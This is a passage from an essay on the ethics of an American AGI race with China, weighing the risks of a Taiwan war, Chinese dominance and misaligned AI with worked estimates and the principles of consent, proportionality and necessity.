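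In the worked example, the verdict depends on which speculative harms someone leaves out.

| Harms left out | Racing is better if Chinese dominance is worse than |
|---|---|
| None | 821 million deaths |
| Misalignment | 1 million deaths |
| Chinese dominance | Restraint is always better |
| Both | Restraint is always better |

Someone who thinks AGI is too speculative to consider should also doubt that a race to build it would frighten China into a war. Leaving out both the war and the dangers of AGI might seem the most consistent choice, but that person could then easily decide that racing makes no difference.

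### The risk to Taiwan

Adding up expected harm leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. In the German Marshall Fund's scenario of a long war, up to about 33,000 Taiwanese die, or 1 in 700. If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of such a war, each person in Taiwan faces an extra 1 in 35,000 risk of death. With 6,000 American deaths, the extra risk for each American is about 1 in 2.8 million, so a Taiwanese person bears about 80 times as much. Americans can vote out a government that races, but the Taiwanese have no vote in the United States or China.

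One reply is that the Taiwanese have an unusually strong interest in preventing Chinese dominance. If the average person in Taiwan would accept a 1 in 100 risk of death to avoid Chinese rule, the lower of the two earlier figures, that person should accept a 1 in 6,250 risk for a race that cut the chance of Chinese dominance by only 1.6 points, as in the middle view. That is several times the added risk of dying in the war. The comparison leaves out injuries, a ruined economy and nuclear weapons, but it suggests that many Taiwanese might reasonably prefer an American race.

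If racing also adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, everyone in Taiwan faces an additional 1 in 100 risk of death, about 350 times the added risk from the conventional war. Everyone in Brazil and Nigeria faces the same additional 1 in 100 risk. Anyone who objects to racing because it endangers people without their consent therefore has a much stronger complaint about misalignment than about a war over Taiwan.

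Taiwanese people might be willing to accept the risk, but that does not mean they have accepted it. Some would put up with Chinese rule to avoid a war, and a majority has no obvious right to risk their lives for another country's AI policy. But Taiwan is also involved in the race. Its companies supply the chips and servers and earn a great deal from them, and its voters choose the government that regulates those exports.

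Washington could also lessen the unfairness without giving up the race. It could consult Taipei before adopting chip controls that might provoke Beijing, and help the island store fuel and build shelters. Increasing the danger to Taiwan for the sake of American AI while holding back a $14 billion arms package would be much harder to defend.

### A war that Beijing would start

Advocates of racing can point out that developing a technology is not an act of war. If China invaded Taiwan because it feared American AI, China would be responsible for the deaths. Most philosophers and lawyers reject preventive war because a country that is growing stronger has not yet attacked anyone.

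But a harm still matters when someone else is more to blame for it. Suppose a shopkeeper plans to testify against a gang and knows it may burn down his street in revenge. The gang would be to blame for the fire, and he may well be right to testify. He and the police should still consider the danger to his neighbours, and move them out first if they can.

Advocates might also fear that counting such harms in full would reward threats, since a rival could veto any American policy by promising to start a war over it. This is a good reason not to give in to blackmail, but it has less force if Chinese leaders would attack out of fear rather than to win concessions, because refusing to concede would not deter them.

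China's responsibility also depends on what the United States is trying to achieve. A country gives its rivals no cause for war by pursuing better medicines and a stronger economy, but if it openly seeks the power to disarm them, it threatens their independence and would share some of the blame if they panicked and attacked. The United States might even start the war itself to protect a monopoly on AGI, which is the more likely kind of preventive attack according to the RAND study.

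Giving less weight to harm that another government chooses to inflict would also weaken the case for racing. Suppose Americans counted such harm at half its value. Halving the weight of deaths in a Taiwan war hardly changes the worked example. But Beijing would also be choosing to impose Chinese dominance, so the harm that racing averts would count half as much, and the break-even loss from dominance would double to about 1.6 billion life-equivalents. A catastrophe caused by an American AGI would keep its full weight because Americans would have built it.

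An advocate could answer that a government has a special duty to protect its citizens from foreign rule, so it cannot treat Chinese dominance as somebody else's wrongdoing. This is a fair reply, but the US government owes that duty to Americans, and the duty would not by itself justify placing extra risk on people in other countries.

### What a state may risk

The ethics of war includes a principle of proportionality, which forbids even a defensive war if its harm would be out of proportion to the good it would achieve. An AGI race is not a war, but the same principle can limit the risks a country may impose on others to defend itself.

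Proportionality differs from comparing totals because some benefits do not count. A war might end a recession by putting people to work in arms factories, but that would not help to justify the killing. Similarly, higher sales for American AI companies or more influence over technical standards could not justify adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a strategic nuclear exchange, the risk that racing adds in the worked example, though preventing the conquest of Taiwan or a worldwide dictatorship might. The milder fears about China leading in AI should therefore not count as reasons for taking such risks, however much money is involved.

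A related principle, necessity, forbids harm that a country could avoid while achieving the same goal. In the invented figures used to compare kinds of restraint, Chinese dominance was about as unlikely under conditional restraint as under racing, and the risks of war and misalignment were lower. If those figures were right, racing would be unnecessary as well as dangerous. An advocate of racing would have to show that the United States could not detect a Chinese race in time to respond.

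Neither principle sets an exact limit on acceptable risk, so critics who invoke proportionality still need estimates of the harm on each side. Restraint can also be disproportionate, because a small reduction in the risk of war would not justify a large increase in the risk that other countries lose their freedom.

Proportionality also stops limiting war if 10^16 future lives are given full weight, because almost any war that slightly reduced the risk of extinction would then be proportionate. People who want a real limit have to say that distant and uncertain benefits cannot justify killing people now. That limit would prevent an advocate of racing from accepting a war to save the far future from dictatorship, and a critic from welcoming the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories because it might delay a misaligned AGI.
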